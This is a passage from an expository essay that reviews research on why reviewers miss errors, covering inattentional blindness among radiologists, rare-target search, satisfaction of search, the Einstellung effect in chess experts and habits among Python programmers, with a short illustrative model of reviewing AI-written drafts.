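*Inattentional blindness in radiology* (Lavender and Greer, 2024) came closer to testing such an instruction. Lavender and Greer showed the same seven scans to 32 radiologists at three cancer centres in Guangzhou, China. After each scan, 18 of them answered a short checklist that included the question "Did you remember to check your blind spots?" Fourteen of those 18 (78%) missed the breast mass, as did 11 of the 14 without a checklist (79%). On the final scan, 16 of the 18 said they had checked their blind spots, so at least 12 said this and still missed the mass.

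This small, student-led study can't rule out a modest benefit from the checklist. Lavender and Greer had calculated that they needed 128 participants, and most of those they recruited were still trainees. But it suggests the original result was not a fluke. The radiologists in Guangzhou did no better than those in the study by Williams and colleagues, though they read about 180 scans a week compared with 41.

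Their answers about the lymph nodes are harder to interpret. When asked directly whether the last scan showed swollen nodes, 58% of the checklist group and 50% of the other group said yes, but people who were guessing could have done about as well. The researchers didn't put the same question to radiologists who had seen a scan without swollen nodes, so nobody knows how many would have said yes anyway.

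### How far a narrow instruction explains the misses

Radiologists who are told to mark nodules may reasonably conclude that the researchers aren't interested in anything else. In ordinary work they have a broader task, and they know that an overlooked cancer could harm the patient and lead to a lawsuit. The miss rates in these experiments may therefore be higher than in clinics.

In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, radiologists had a broader task, which was to report any region that concerned them. They read eight abdominal CT scans of people they were told were donating either a liver or a kidney. Two of the scans showed an abnormal kidney and two an abnormal liver. The radiologists searched the organ they had been told about more thoroughly, but they didn't find significantly more of its abnormalities. On average they reported 1.76 of the four abnormalities, or 44%.

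That result weakens the case that an instruction alone determines what radiologists miss. When their task included looking for anything of concern, they did about equally well in the organ they had not been told about. But they still missed more than half of the abnormalities overall, so the broader task didn't make them reliable. Finding some abnormalities may also have made them more alert as the session went on, and the published results don't report separately on the first abnormality each radiologist saw.

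It is difficult to design an experiment that is both realistic and a strict test of inattentional blindness. If radiologists may report anything abnormal, they devote some attention to looking for unexpected findings, so a miss may not be inattentional blindness. A gorilla in the scan avoids this problem because nobody is looking for one, but for the same reason it is a poor substitute for a tumour.

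### Whether experience helps

Experts might notice more because a familiar task leaves them with attention to spare, or less because they have learned to concentrate on the places and features that usually matter. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons of more and less experienced people, including nurses, police officers, basketball players and radiologists. Overall, 56% of the experts and 62% of the novices missed the unexpected object.

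The experts' odds of noticing were 1.33 times those of the novices, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit of expertise, no benefit or a small disadvantage. Whether the object was relevant to the experts' work made no clear difference. The total of 1,153 participants somewhat overstates the evidence. The chiropractic study had 51 students but contributes 129 to the total, apparently because the analysis counted each student once for every gorilla.

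The individual studies have sharply conflicting results. In a simulated traffic stop, 50 of 75 experienced police officers noticed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 42 of 100 trainees. But when anaesthetists and medical students watched a simulated operation, the students noticed more of the unexpected problems, which included the patient's head moving. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, likewise conclude that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. Some of these differences probably depend on what each group had learned to look for. Police officers have good reason to watch for guns at every traffic stop, so the gun may not have been entirely unexpected.

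Hiring people with better concentration may not help either. Tests of attention and working memory predict how well people divide their attention between tasks. But Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 articles, which found little sign that such tests predict who will notice an unexpected object. They suggest that training could still help by making some unexpected objects expected, as the list of abnormalities did for the breast mass.

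### What people retain of an object they deny seeing

A radiologist who reports nothing may still have taken in something. In experiments by Nartker and colleagues, people who denied seeing an object did better than chance at locating it, though the effect was small. More than 25,000 people took part, each in a single critical trial. In one experiment, a red line appeared beside a cross, and 28.6% of people said they had noticed nothing unusual. Of these, 63.6% then chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The result would be about the same if a quarter of them had known the side and the rest had guessed.

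In a larger experiment, 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still did better than chance as a group, so the effect did not come only from people who were unsure. When an object crossed the screen for five seconds, people who denied noticing it could tell its colour and shape slightly better than chance, but not which side it had been on.

To estimate how reluctant people were to report an object, Nartker and colleagues pooled each person's single answer as if one observer had given them all. In the last experiment, 71% of people said yes when an object had appeared and 7.2% when none had. Those rates give a discriminability of about 2 and a criterion of 0.45. With a neutral criterion, the same observer would report about 84% of the objects. Under the standard signal detection model, caution in answering accounts for nearly half of the misses, and weak evidence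 accounts for the rest.

Other researchers found no such trace. In *Now or never*, people who said they had noticed nothing chose the correct shape 10.4% of the time when the object had been visible for 1.5 seconds and 8.3% when it had been visible for five, compared with the 11.1% expected from guessing. But the confidence intervals extended up to 16.7% and 14.3%, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the larger study. A reviewer whose comments appeared with the paper by Nartker and colleagues called its conclusion "modest but important" and linked it to poor methods for collecting people's reports after the event.

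The experiments with radiologists had no comparison group who saw the final scan without the gorilla or the breast mass, so we can't rule out that some who reported nothing had a vague impression they didn't trust. In Guangzhou, 86% of those without a checklist said that the last scan had seemed different from the others, although most had missed the mass. They may have sensed something, or the question may have suggested the answer. This makes no difference to the patient, because the mass goes unreported either way.

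It is also still unclear how much of inattentional blindness comes from expectation. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, Rensink asks whether people fail to report an object because they weren't attending to it or because they weren't expecting it, and whether they never consciously saw it or saw it and forgot.

Most experiments can't separate attention from expectation, because the object is both unattended and unexpected. In *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness*, people knew what to look for. Twenty-five of them did a difficult search for a circle among rings with tiny gaps, and they missed it 37% of the time. On the 33rd trial, the gaps suddenly became five times as wide, which should have made the circle easy to find, but 36% still missed it. Once people had seen that the search had become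 easy, the miss rate fell to 5%.

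## How rare errors and early finds end a search too soon

Reviewers who know exactly what to look for can still stop searching too soon because of how much they expect to find. An airport screener who has checked a thousand harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless too. A radiologist who finds a broken rib may feel that it explains the patient's pain and stop looking for other injuries.

### Searching for something rare

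In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. Researchers have since found it in searches for driving hazards, dangerous items in luggage and signs of disease, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

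Some of the laboratory misses may have occurred because people, after hundreds of "no" answers, pressed the "no" key before they had finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff found that people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last response. Hasty key presses are a less likely explanation for misses by radiologists, who have to write a report on each case.

Breast cancer is rare among women screened for it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this rarity affects specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening under invented names, raising the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each mammogram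 went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising a test case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

In routine screening, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). In the later session, they missed an average of 12% of the same cancers. All six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The cancers were therefore detectable, though some were hard to see. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy mammograms in routine screening and 27% in the later session, but chance could explain that difference.

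The two conditions differed in more than prevalence. No patient's treatment depended on the answers in the later session, which Evans and colleagues think should, if anything, have made the radiologists less motivated. But the radiologists also knew that researchers would check their answers. A cleaner comparison would be hard to design, because radiologists would notice at once if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer.

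The criterion, calculated from the published rates, was about −0.3 in the later session and 0.2 in routine screening, so the radiologists wanted more evidence before reporting a cancer in routine screening. Discriminability also seems to have been lower in routine screening, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8, although these are rough estimates from pooled results. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large average rise in the criterion when targets were rare, but no reliable change in discriminability. They found no clear difference between professionals and novices. The true rise may be smaller than this average, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

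In a leading model of the prevalence effect, a second threshold determines how long a person searches before giving up. People who rarely find anything may stop sooner and leave part of the image unexamined. They may also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, telling people to report more doubtful cases would not help much, because people whose minds have wandered may not notice anything doubtful.

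Searchers also seem to learn how common each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain some of these misses. The same problem could arise in mammography. Mitroff and Biggs note in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that architectural distortion, a possible sign of breast cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

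### When it is rational to miss more

A reviewer who misses more when errors are rare may be making the best use of uncertain evidence. Suppose an item gives an impression of strength x, measured from the midpoint between the average sound item and the average faulty one. In the standard model, a faulty item is e^(d′x) times as likely as a sound item to give that impression. If a share p of the items are faulty, there are p/(1 − p) faulty items for every sound one. The odds that this item is faulty are therefore e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p). A reviewer who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should report the item when those odds exceed 1, which happens when x is greater than c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′, the formula from the first section.

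With d′ = 2, lowering p from 50% to 1% raises the best criterion from 0 to about 2.3 and cuts the share of faulty items the reviewer catches from 84% to about 10%.

The higher criterion makes the reviewer miss most of the faulty items, but it results in fewer mistakes overall when faults are rare. If 100 of 10,000 items are faulty, the reviewer misses about 90 of them and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of about 95 mistakes. With the criterion at 0, the reviewer would miss only about 16 faulty items but would raise about 1,570 false alarms, for a total of about 1,586 mistakes.

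The answer changes if a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is k times as bad, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/(kp)] / d′

When 1% of items are faulty and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is again 0. The reviewer should accept the 1,570 false alarms to catch 84 of the 100 faulty items.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much the radiologists in the mammogram study minded each kind of mistake. In routine screening, at a prevalence of 1%, their error rates fit treating a miss as about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. In the later session, the estimated ratio is below 2. If their values had stayed the same, they should have reported far more in the later session than they did. They may have cared less about misses when no patient was at risk, or their criterion may have moved less than the formula implies it should. Either way, they treated a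 miss in the clinic as much worse than a false alarm.

Whether 80 is the right ratio depends on how many healthy women it is worth calling back to find one more cancer. If it is worth calling back more than 80, the radiologists' criterion was too high, and they may have given too much weight to false alarms relative to missed cancers. The follow-up examination usually reveals a false alarm, but a missed cancer may go unnoticed until a later screening, when it turns out to have been visible on the earlier mammogram.

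People don't adjust fully to the consequences of a miss, even when experimenters make them explicit. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward. Feedback can strengthen the effect of frequency. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion for reporting a target rose more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was present.

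Without feedback, the prevalence effect is usually smaller and sometimes reverses. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time, they count more doubtful items as members of a category once its clear members become rare. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn what they missed.

### Stopping after the first find

Satisfaction of search is the tendency to miss a further abnormality after finding one in the same image. By one estimate in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, it accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology. It can do particular harm when the first find is a false alarm and the radiologist then overlooks a cancer.

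Researchers measure this effect by comparing how people respond to the same abnormality with and without another one present. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) asked 20 radiologists to read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated lung nodule added and once without. Half the X-rays also showed another abnormality. The added nodule made radiologists more reluctant to report the other abnormalities, although they spent about as long on each image either way. *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* reports the same reluctance in a study of 20 radiologists who followed a spoken checklist.

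In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 radiologists on pictures of forests with faint human faces blended into them. The radiologists found 68.5% of the hard-to-see faces when these appeared alone, but only 50.0% when the same picture also contained an obvious face. Sixty people without medical training found 58.3% and 48.1%, respectively. The pictures aren't medical images, but they allowed Hollingworth and colleagues to place exactly the same target in both conditions.

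Some studies have exaggerated the effect by counting only targets that people could have found second. People usually find the easier of two targets first, so the remaining one is harder on average, even if the first find has no influence on the search. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this. After finding the obvious face, their untrained participants found 46.2% of the faint ones, compared with the 55.4% expected if the first find had made no difference.

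Researchers disagree about why radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes miss others. The original explanation, from the 1960s, was that they were satisfied with their first find and stopped looking. The unchanged reading times in several X-ray studies seem to contradict this. So do the eye movements in another study, where radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

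But total reading time includes the time spent examining and reporting the first abnormality, which can hide a shorter search for the second. Hollingworth and colleagues subtracted that time for their untrained participants. Those who found the obvious face but missed the faint one searched for 12.8 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a faint face that appeared alone. People who kept searching longer after a first find also tended to show less satisfaction of search. In an earlier CT study, radiologists spent 9 seconds longer on the slices containing an added nodule but 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan.

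A second explanation is that finding one target prepares people to see others like it. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, people missed a second target less often when it resembled the first, and least often when the two were identical. They still missed some identical targets, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

The first target may also use up attention and memory that the searcher needs for the second. In experiments, people missed fewer of the remaining targets when each one disappeared from the screen as soon as they found it. A shortage of attention or memory could explain why people miss an abnormality even after looking at it, which early stopping cannot. The three explanations are compatible, and each may apply to some of the misses.

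Stothart and Brockmole found that people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first. This may be why planted errors can have opposite effects on reviewers. Someone who finds a wrong date may see it as the only mistake in an otherwise careful report, or as a reason to distrust every other date.

### When a source makes fewer errors

When a source of work improves, such as an AI system whose newer versions make fewer mistakes, the prevalence effect may cause reviewers to miss a larger share of the remaining errors. The total number they miss can still fall.

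The following figures are illustrative. They assume a reviewer with d′ = 2 who checks 1,000 statements, considers misses and false alarms equally bad, and uses the best criterion for the share of errors they expect.

| Errors present | Share the reviewer expects | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 54 | 16 |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 18 |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | fewer than 1 |

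In the first two rows, the source improves and the reviewer's expectations adjust to match. The share of errors missed rises from 54% to 90%, but the number missed falls from 54 to 9. A manager who looked only at the detection rate would think review had become much worse, although the finished text contains far fewer errors.

The total number of missed errors falls only if the number of errors drops by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. In the same model, a source that improves from 50% faulty statements to 35% would leave slightly more errors after review, 86 instead of 79. A lower total also does not guarantee less harm, since one wrong drug dose can matter more than 50 wrong page numbers.

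In the third row, the source has improved but the reviewer still expects as many errors as before. This reviewer catches four more errors than one who expects the new, lower error rate, but also raises about 17 more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worthwhile if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

In the last row, the most harmful case, the reviewer expects a reliable source and gets an unreliable one. The text contains as many errors as in the first row, but the reviewer misses 90 instead of 54. Anything that makes work look more accurate than it is could have this effect.

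No published experiment seems to have varied how often AI-written drafts contain errors and measured what share of those errors reviewers catch. The nearest evidence comes from people who label images to train AI systems to detect rare events. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one study it reports, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one.

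Combining several people's answers usually reduced misses, but not in that condition. A majority vote helps only if most people are right. If each of seven labellers independently missed 60% of the targets, a majority vote would miss about 71%. Adding reviewers who share the same expectation can therefore make detection worse under majority voting. Following up every target that even one reviewer reports would catch more.

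## How a first solution hides a better one from chess experts

A radiologist who has just found one abnormality may overlook a second. Similarly, people who have thought of a workable solution to a problem may miss a better one, even one they would normally find easily. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with imaginary water jugs. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe one of his problems. People had jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units, and had to measure out exactly 100. They could fill and empty the jugs as often as they liked, but they always had to fill them to the top. The answer is to fill the largest jug, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jug, and then fill the smallest jug twice:

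127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

The same method solved all five opening problems. Luchins then gave people jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. More than 80% of people used the long method on problems of this kind. This did little harm, because they still got the right answer.

The next problem was a stricter test because the practised method didn't solve it. With jugs of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, that method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, and only 28 − 3 works. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that 64% of people who had practised the method failed to solve the problem, compared with 5% of a control group who had skipped the opening problems.

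In a 1950 paper quoted by Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for experiments, Luchins and a co-author wrote that most attempts to prevent or weaken the habit of reusing a familiar method had failed. But Binz and Schulz (2021) argue that the habit can be a rational way to save effort, since looking for a new method takes time and the old one usually works.

### Two ways to checkmate

Luchins's participants had practised for only a few minutes, so his results show little about experts. Chess is a better test because good players know hundreds of standard manoeuvres and have numerical ratings based on their results against each other. On the Elo scale, the average rated player scores 1500 and the standard deviation is 200 points.

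Pertti Saariluoma tested this in 1990 with two groups of six players. One group saw positions with a familiar good solution and a less familiar, better one. They gave the better solution in 11% of their answers and the familiar one in 67%. The other group saw nearly the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. They gave the better solution in 69% of their answers. However, most of these players were not especially strong, and Saariluoma did not check whether the individual players who missed a better solution were able to find it.

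Bilalić and colleagues added that check and recruited stronger players. Their main position contained two ways to win. The first was smothered mate, which good players learn as children. The attacker gives up the queen, the strongest piece, to lure an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, and a knight then delivers checkmate. Smothered mate took five moves in this position, while the second, less familiar way took only three.

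The researchers asked players to find the shortest win, gave them unlimited time and had them think aloud. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw a control position in which one black bishop stood on a different square, which ruled out smothered mate but still allowed the three-move mate. A separate group of weaker players saw only the control position.

| Group (average rating) | Players | Found the short mate when smothered mate was possible | Found it when smothered mate was impossible |
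|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (2554) | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters (2443) | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (2305) | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (2129) | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (1895) | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (1677) | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (1506) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

Every player in the top four groups noticed smothered mate first, then looked for a shorter solution. All the grandmasters found the three-move solution. Most of the others didn't, although every one of them could find it once smothered mate was no longer possible.

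Comparing the experts with weaker players shows the size of the loss. When the familiar solution was present, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as Class B players. The players in each comparison are roughly 550 to 630 rating points apart, or about three standard deviations. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3 points in 100 games.

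These groups were small, so the estimate is rough. Three of the six international masters found the short mate, and one different result would have moved their score by 17 percentage points. The equal scores of the candidate masters and Class C players are even less informative, because both groups scored zero, the lowest possible score.

A second experiment supports the estimate. It used four harder positions and an easy one, each with a familiar good move and a less obvious, better one. Players were now told to find the best move, as they would try to in a real game, and had five minutes for each position. On the four harder positions, the strongest group (international masters and grandmasters) found 92% of the best moves, masters found 69% and candidate masters 35%. Players about three standard deviations weaker than each group scored 91%, 66% and 47% respectively when the familiar move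 was unavailable. Again, every expert who missed a best move found it once the familiar move was removed.

Other experts did not expect such large effects. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates in the first position to 12 strong players and asked how many people would find the shorter one. They guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would, but only 18% and 0% did. One remarked that "No Master would miss" it. These players already knew the answer when they guessed, which presumably made the short mate look more obvious than it was. Anyone who judges a colleague's miss after learning where the error was also knows the answer already.

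### Where the players looked

The players' spoken comments showed that they were looking for a shorter mate, but not why they failed to find it. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet therefore tracked the eye movements of new groups of candidate masters. One group saw the position with both mates and the other saw the control position.

As before, nobody in the first group found the shorter mate and everybody in the second group did. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a 2010 review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes where the players looked. Players in the first group said they were looking for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter mate. Players in the second group divided their attention more evenly at first, then concentrated on the key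 squares shortly before they announced the solution.

The players seem to have described their efforts honestly. When the researchers told them that the first position had also contained the three-move mate, one insisted that it must have been a different problem: "I would have noticed such a simple solution." The experiment with clicks on a remembered scene showed that people know little about where they have looked, so a player could sincerely believe he had searched the whole board even if he had not.

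Bilalić and colleagues explain the result as a loop:

1. Familiar features of the problem bring an idea to mind.
2. The idea directs attention to the parts of the problem that matter to it.
3. What the person finds there tends to support the idea.
4. The idea now seems stronger, so attention stays where it is.

A player who thinks of smothered mate looks at the queen, the knight and the squares around the king, and confirms that the sequence works. When the player then looks for another solution, those pieces and squares still stand out most, and any new idea is likely to start from them. The player never decides to ignore the alternatives, so has no reason to feel biased.

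The experiment supports the first half of this loop better than the second. Removing smothered mate changed both where the players looked and whether they succeeded, so the familiar idea probably affected both. But the players may have looked where they did only because of what they were already thinking. To show that looking in the wrong place caused the failure, researchers would have to redirect the players' gaze, for instance by highlighting the other squares, and see whether more players found the short mate. It is also unknown how confident the players were in smothered mate, or whether their confidence grew as they looked.

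Another possibility is that many players gave up too soon to find the short mate. In the first chess experiment, candidate masters who missed it had looked for a median of only 8 seconds after finding the familiar mate. In the control position, candidate masters needed an average of 120 seconds to find the short mate. For masters the figures were 8 and 44 seconds, and for international masters 9 and 23.

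Bilalić and colleagues reject low motivation as the reason some players missed the short mate, because those who found it had searched for no longer. This is a good argument about differences between players, but it doesn't show that those who missed the mate would still have missed it after two minutes. Players who already had a forced win had little reason to search that long, whereas those in the control position had to keep looking until they found a solution.

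The times in the control position may overstate how long players needed to search, because the earlier idea continued to distract them. Experts who had already seen the position with both mates took 78 seconds to solve the control position, while others of similar strength who had not seen it took 37. Bilalić and McLeod also report that players in the eye-tracking study took an average of 37 seconds to settle on smothered mate. If both figures are right, those players searched for about as long as others needed to find the short mate, so stopping early can't fully explain why they missed it.

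Researchers disagree in much the same way about satisfaction of search in radiology. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, suggest that it could share a cause with the Einstellung effect. An obvious abnormality might direct a radiologist's attention to similar features and away from subtler ones. Their experiments tested only chess players.

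### When the familiar move is a blunder

In the positions with two mates, the first idea was correct. A reviewer's first idea may be wrong, so it matters whether people notice when the familiar solution fails. Sheridan and Reingold tested this with 17 experts, with an average rating of 2223, and 17 novices, who were unrated but active club players.

Each player had up to three minutes per position to choose White's best move. Four of the 12 positions seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but Black's pieces prevented it. The first move of this apparent checkmate was still fairly good in the first of the four positions, but in the other three it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position. In all four, the best move was elsewhere on the board.

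Experts first looked at the corner after an average of 0.4 seconds and novices after 0.7, and most players later said they had considered the familiar move first. When that move was fairly good, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it. When it was a blunder, none of the experts and only a minority of the novices chose it.

The eye movements showed the same difference. The 16 players who chose the fairly good move kept looking at the corner throughout the trial, and the experts among them were no better than the novices at looking away. The nine experts who found the best move spent less and less of their time looking there. When the familiar move was a blunder, both experts and novices gradually looked away.

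The nine successful experts returned to the corner more and more often, but for shorter looks than the players who stayed with the familiar move. Their comments suggest that they first ruled out checkmate in the corner and then examined the rest of the board. Some also worked out how a piece from elsewhere could later join the attack, which gave them a reason to look back. Sheridan and Reingold therefore warn against relying only on the total time someone spends looking at an area, because that time may reflect either a fixed idea or a plan that includes the area.

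They suggest that a blunder gives the player feedback. A player who imagines the familiar move and sees that the opponent's reply refutes it knows that the problem is still unsolved and has a reason to keep looking. A move that is good but not the best gives no such warning. Luchins's participants did get a warning in the 28, 76 and 3 problem, because the practised method gave 42 instead of 25, but most of them still failed. Someone who knows that an idea is wrong may reject it and still not find another.

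The comparison has weaknesses. Only one position had a fairly good familiar move, and it always came before the three with blunders. The positions also differed in other ways, and players may have become more suspicious of easy checkmates as the session went on. Avoiding a blunder is easier than finding the best move, so the result doesn't mean all the experts solved the last three positions.

In the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, however, some experts missed the best move in a position where the familiar move looked promising but led to a forced loss. Of the strongest group, 75% found the best move, their lowest score on any position, compared with 67% of masters and 13% of candidate masters. All of them noticed the familiar move first. Experts can evidently fall for a familiar move that loses, perhaps when its refutation is harder to see than it was in Sheridan and Reingold's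 positions. If so, people drop a bad first idea only when they check it far enough to discover that it is bad.

### Does expertise make people inflexible?

Some psychologists have argued that experts perform familiar procedures so automatically that they find it hard to do anything else. Several studies seem to support this view. In one, deep changes to the rules of bridge caused experts more trouble than they caused novices, although the experts still played better. In another, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles designed so that baseball terms would suggest the wrong answer.

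Bilalić and colleagues object that none of these studies tested experts on the work they were expert in. Bridge with new rules is a different game, and carrying drinks is a different skill from judging angles. In a better-controlled repetition of the tilted-glass study, people with more experience of handling liquids did better, the opposite of the original result.

Stronger chess players, tested within their own field, were better at resisting the familiar solution. In the first experiment, a drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding the short mate by a factor of about 3.7. The researchers also showed the position with both mates to some players weaker than candidate masters, and all of them missed the short one, so there was no sign that beginners notice what experts miss.

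Sheridan and Reingold's position with the fairly good move is a partial exception, because experts and novices chose that move equally often. Even there, the experts who avoided it found the best move, and experts chose better moves overall.

Most experts do much worse when the familiar idea is available than when it isn't, but they still do at least as well as weaker players facing the same position, and usually better. Whether they seem inflexible therefore depends on the comparison. Their expertise also supplies the idea that misleads them, since a player who has never heard of smothered mate can't get stuck on it.

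The grandmasters seem to have done better because they knew more, not because they were more open-minded in general. In the first experiment, they thought of smothered mate first, like everyone else, and then found the shorter mate after a median of 7 seconds. In the second experiment, the strongest group saw the better move at once in 50% of cases, compared with 25% for masters and 9% for candidate masters. Bilalić and colleagues think that such players have stored so many patterns in such detail that even a rare solution comes to mind quickly.

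A third experiment was designed to reduce this difference in knowledge. Twelve players who specialised in a particular opening each saw three positions from it. In the first, a standard pawn advance was the best plan. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, which made the advance a mistake. All twelve players solved both. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, which made the advance good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the seven masters and candidate masters did.

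In this case the familiar idea led players to reject a plan. Most of them mentioned the pawn advance and then dismissed it, apparently because the bishop had just ruled it out. The best players disliked the other plans, so they came back to the advance and noticed the knight's effect. Reviewers may make a similar mistake when they object to a sound passage because it contains something that was wrong in the last document they checked.

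Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the remedy for inflexibility is more expertise. That advice is more useful to an ambitious chess player than to an organisation that needs work checked. The grandmasters were more than five standard deviations above the average rated player, and even one of them failed on the final position of the third experiment. The candidate masters were three standard deviations above the average, and nearly all of them settled for the familiar solution when the alternative was hard to see. On the easiest position in the second experiment, they all found the best move. How well someone resists a first idea therefore depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as on their skill.

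### A better move and a real mistake

Missing a better move is different from missing an error. In the position with two mates, smothered mate wins by force, so a player who chooses it in a real game still gets the full point, two moves later than with the other mate. There is no error to report, so the player has not made a miss as defined here. The player has failed to think of a move, whereas a reviewer who overlooks a wrong figure has failed to notice something that is there.

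A chess player also has to find a solution, starting from an idea in the player's own memory, while a reviewer judges a solution that someone else produced. This difference could weaken the effect, because people may examine another person's idea more critically than their own. It could also strengthen the effect, because the reviewer sees a finished answer before having a chance to think of another. Bilalić and McLeod suggest that the effect occurs in medicine when a doctor takes over a patient along with a colleague's diagnosis and then overlooks details that contradict it.

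They go further and treat many other biases, including those of jurors and job interviewers, as variations of the Einstellung effect. There is little evidence for this. The effects look alike, but the 2010 review presents a common mechanism as a proposal for future research. Programmers who keep to a familiar approach are more like the chess experts, since they too have to produce solutions.

Some of the chess players did make real errors, however. Of the 16 players who chose the fairly good move in Sheridan and Reingold's experiment, two experts and four novices had not ruled out checkmate, although one of Black's pieces prevented it. One expert later admitted wrongly thinking that the move led to mate. The defending piece was in plain view, and all six players had plenty of time. As in the Moses illusion, they seem to have accepted a rough match.

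The experts among them come closest to missing something because of what they expected, but there were only two, and they were choosing a move, not checking one. A more direct test would ask strong players whether someone else's proposed move was sound. Half the moves could follow a familiar pattern and half could be unfamiliar, with equally serious flaws hidden in some of each. If players missed more flaws in the familiar moves without also wrongly rejecting fewer of the sound familiar ones, familiarity would have made them worse at telling good moves from bad.

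## How a familiar approach limits programmers and code reviewers

Programmers, like chess players, build up a stock of standard solutions. In code, a mental set can be a habitual way of writing something. For example, a Python programmer who needs each item in a list and its position may always count through the positions with the function `range`, although `enumerate` supplies both together. Either method gives the right answer, so the habit does little harm.

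A programmer's first diagnosis of a bug can limit which code they read and which tests they run. Suppose an online shop charges some customers the wrong total and the programmer suspects a rounding error. They will read the lines that do arithmetic and test prices that need rounding. If the program is actually applying a discount twice, those lines may look correct and those tests may all pass.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to pay more attention to information that supports one's beliefs. According to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, this bias sometimes leads programmers to misidentify the cause of a failure. Software professionals also tend to search only the parts of the documentation they already know.

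### An attempt to break programmers' habits

Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, tested two ways of getting programmers to drop a habit. They first gave 129 Python developers a short task with four steps. Developers could write each step in a common way or in a way that runs faster and that a style guide recommends. They also ticked the functions they knew on a list. Those who wrote the common version of a step but had ticked the recommended one counted as having a mental set, and 57 of the 129 (44%) had at least one:

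- 26 checked what type of data they had with `type` instead of `isinstance`.
- 19 went through the characters of a text with a loop instead of a more compact expression.
- 17 counted through a list with `range` instead of `enumerate`.
- 14 added up numbers with a loop instead of the built-in `sum`.

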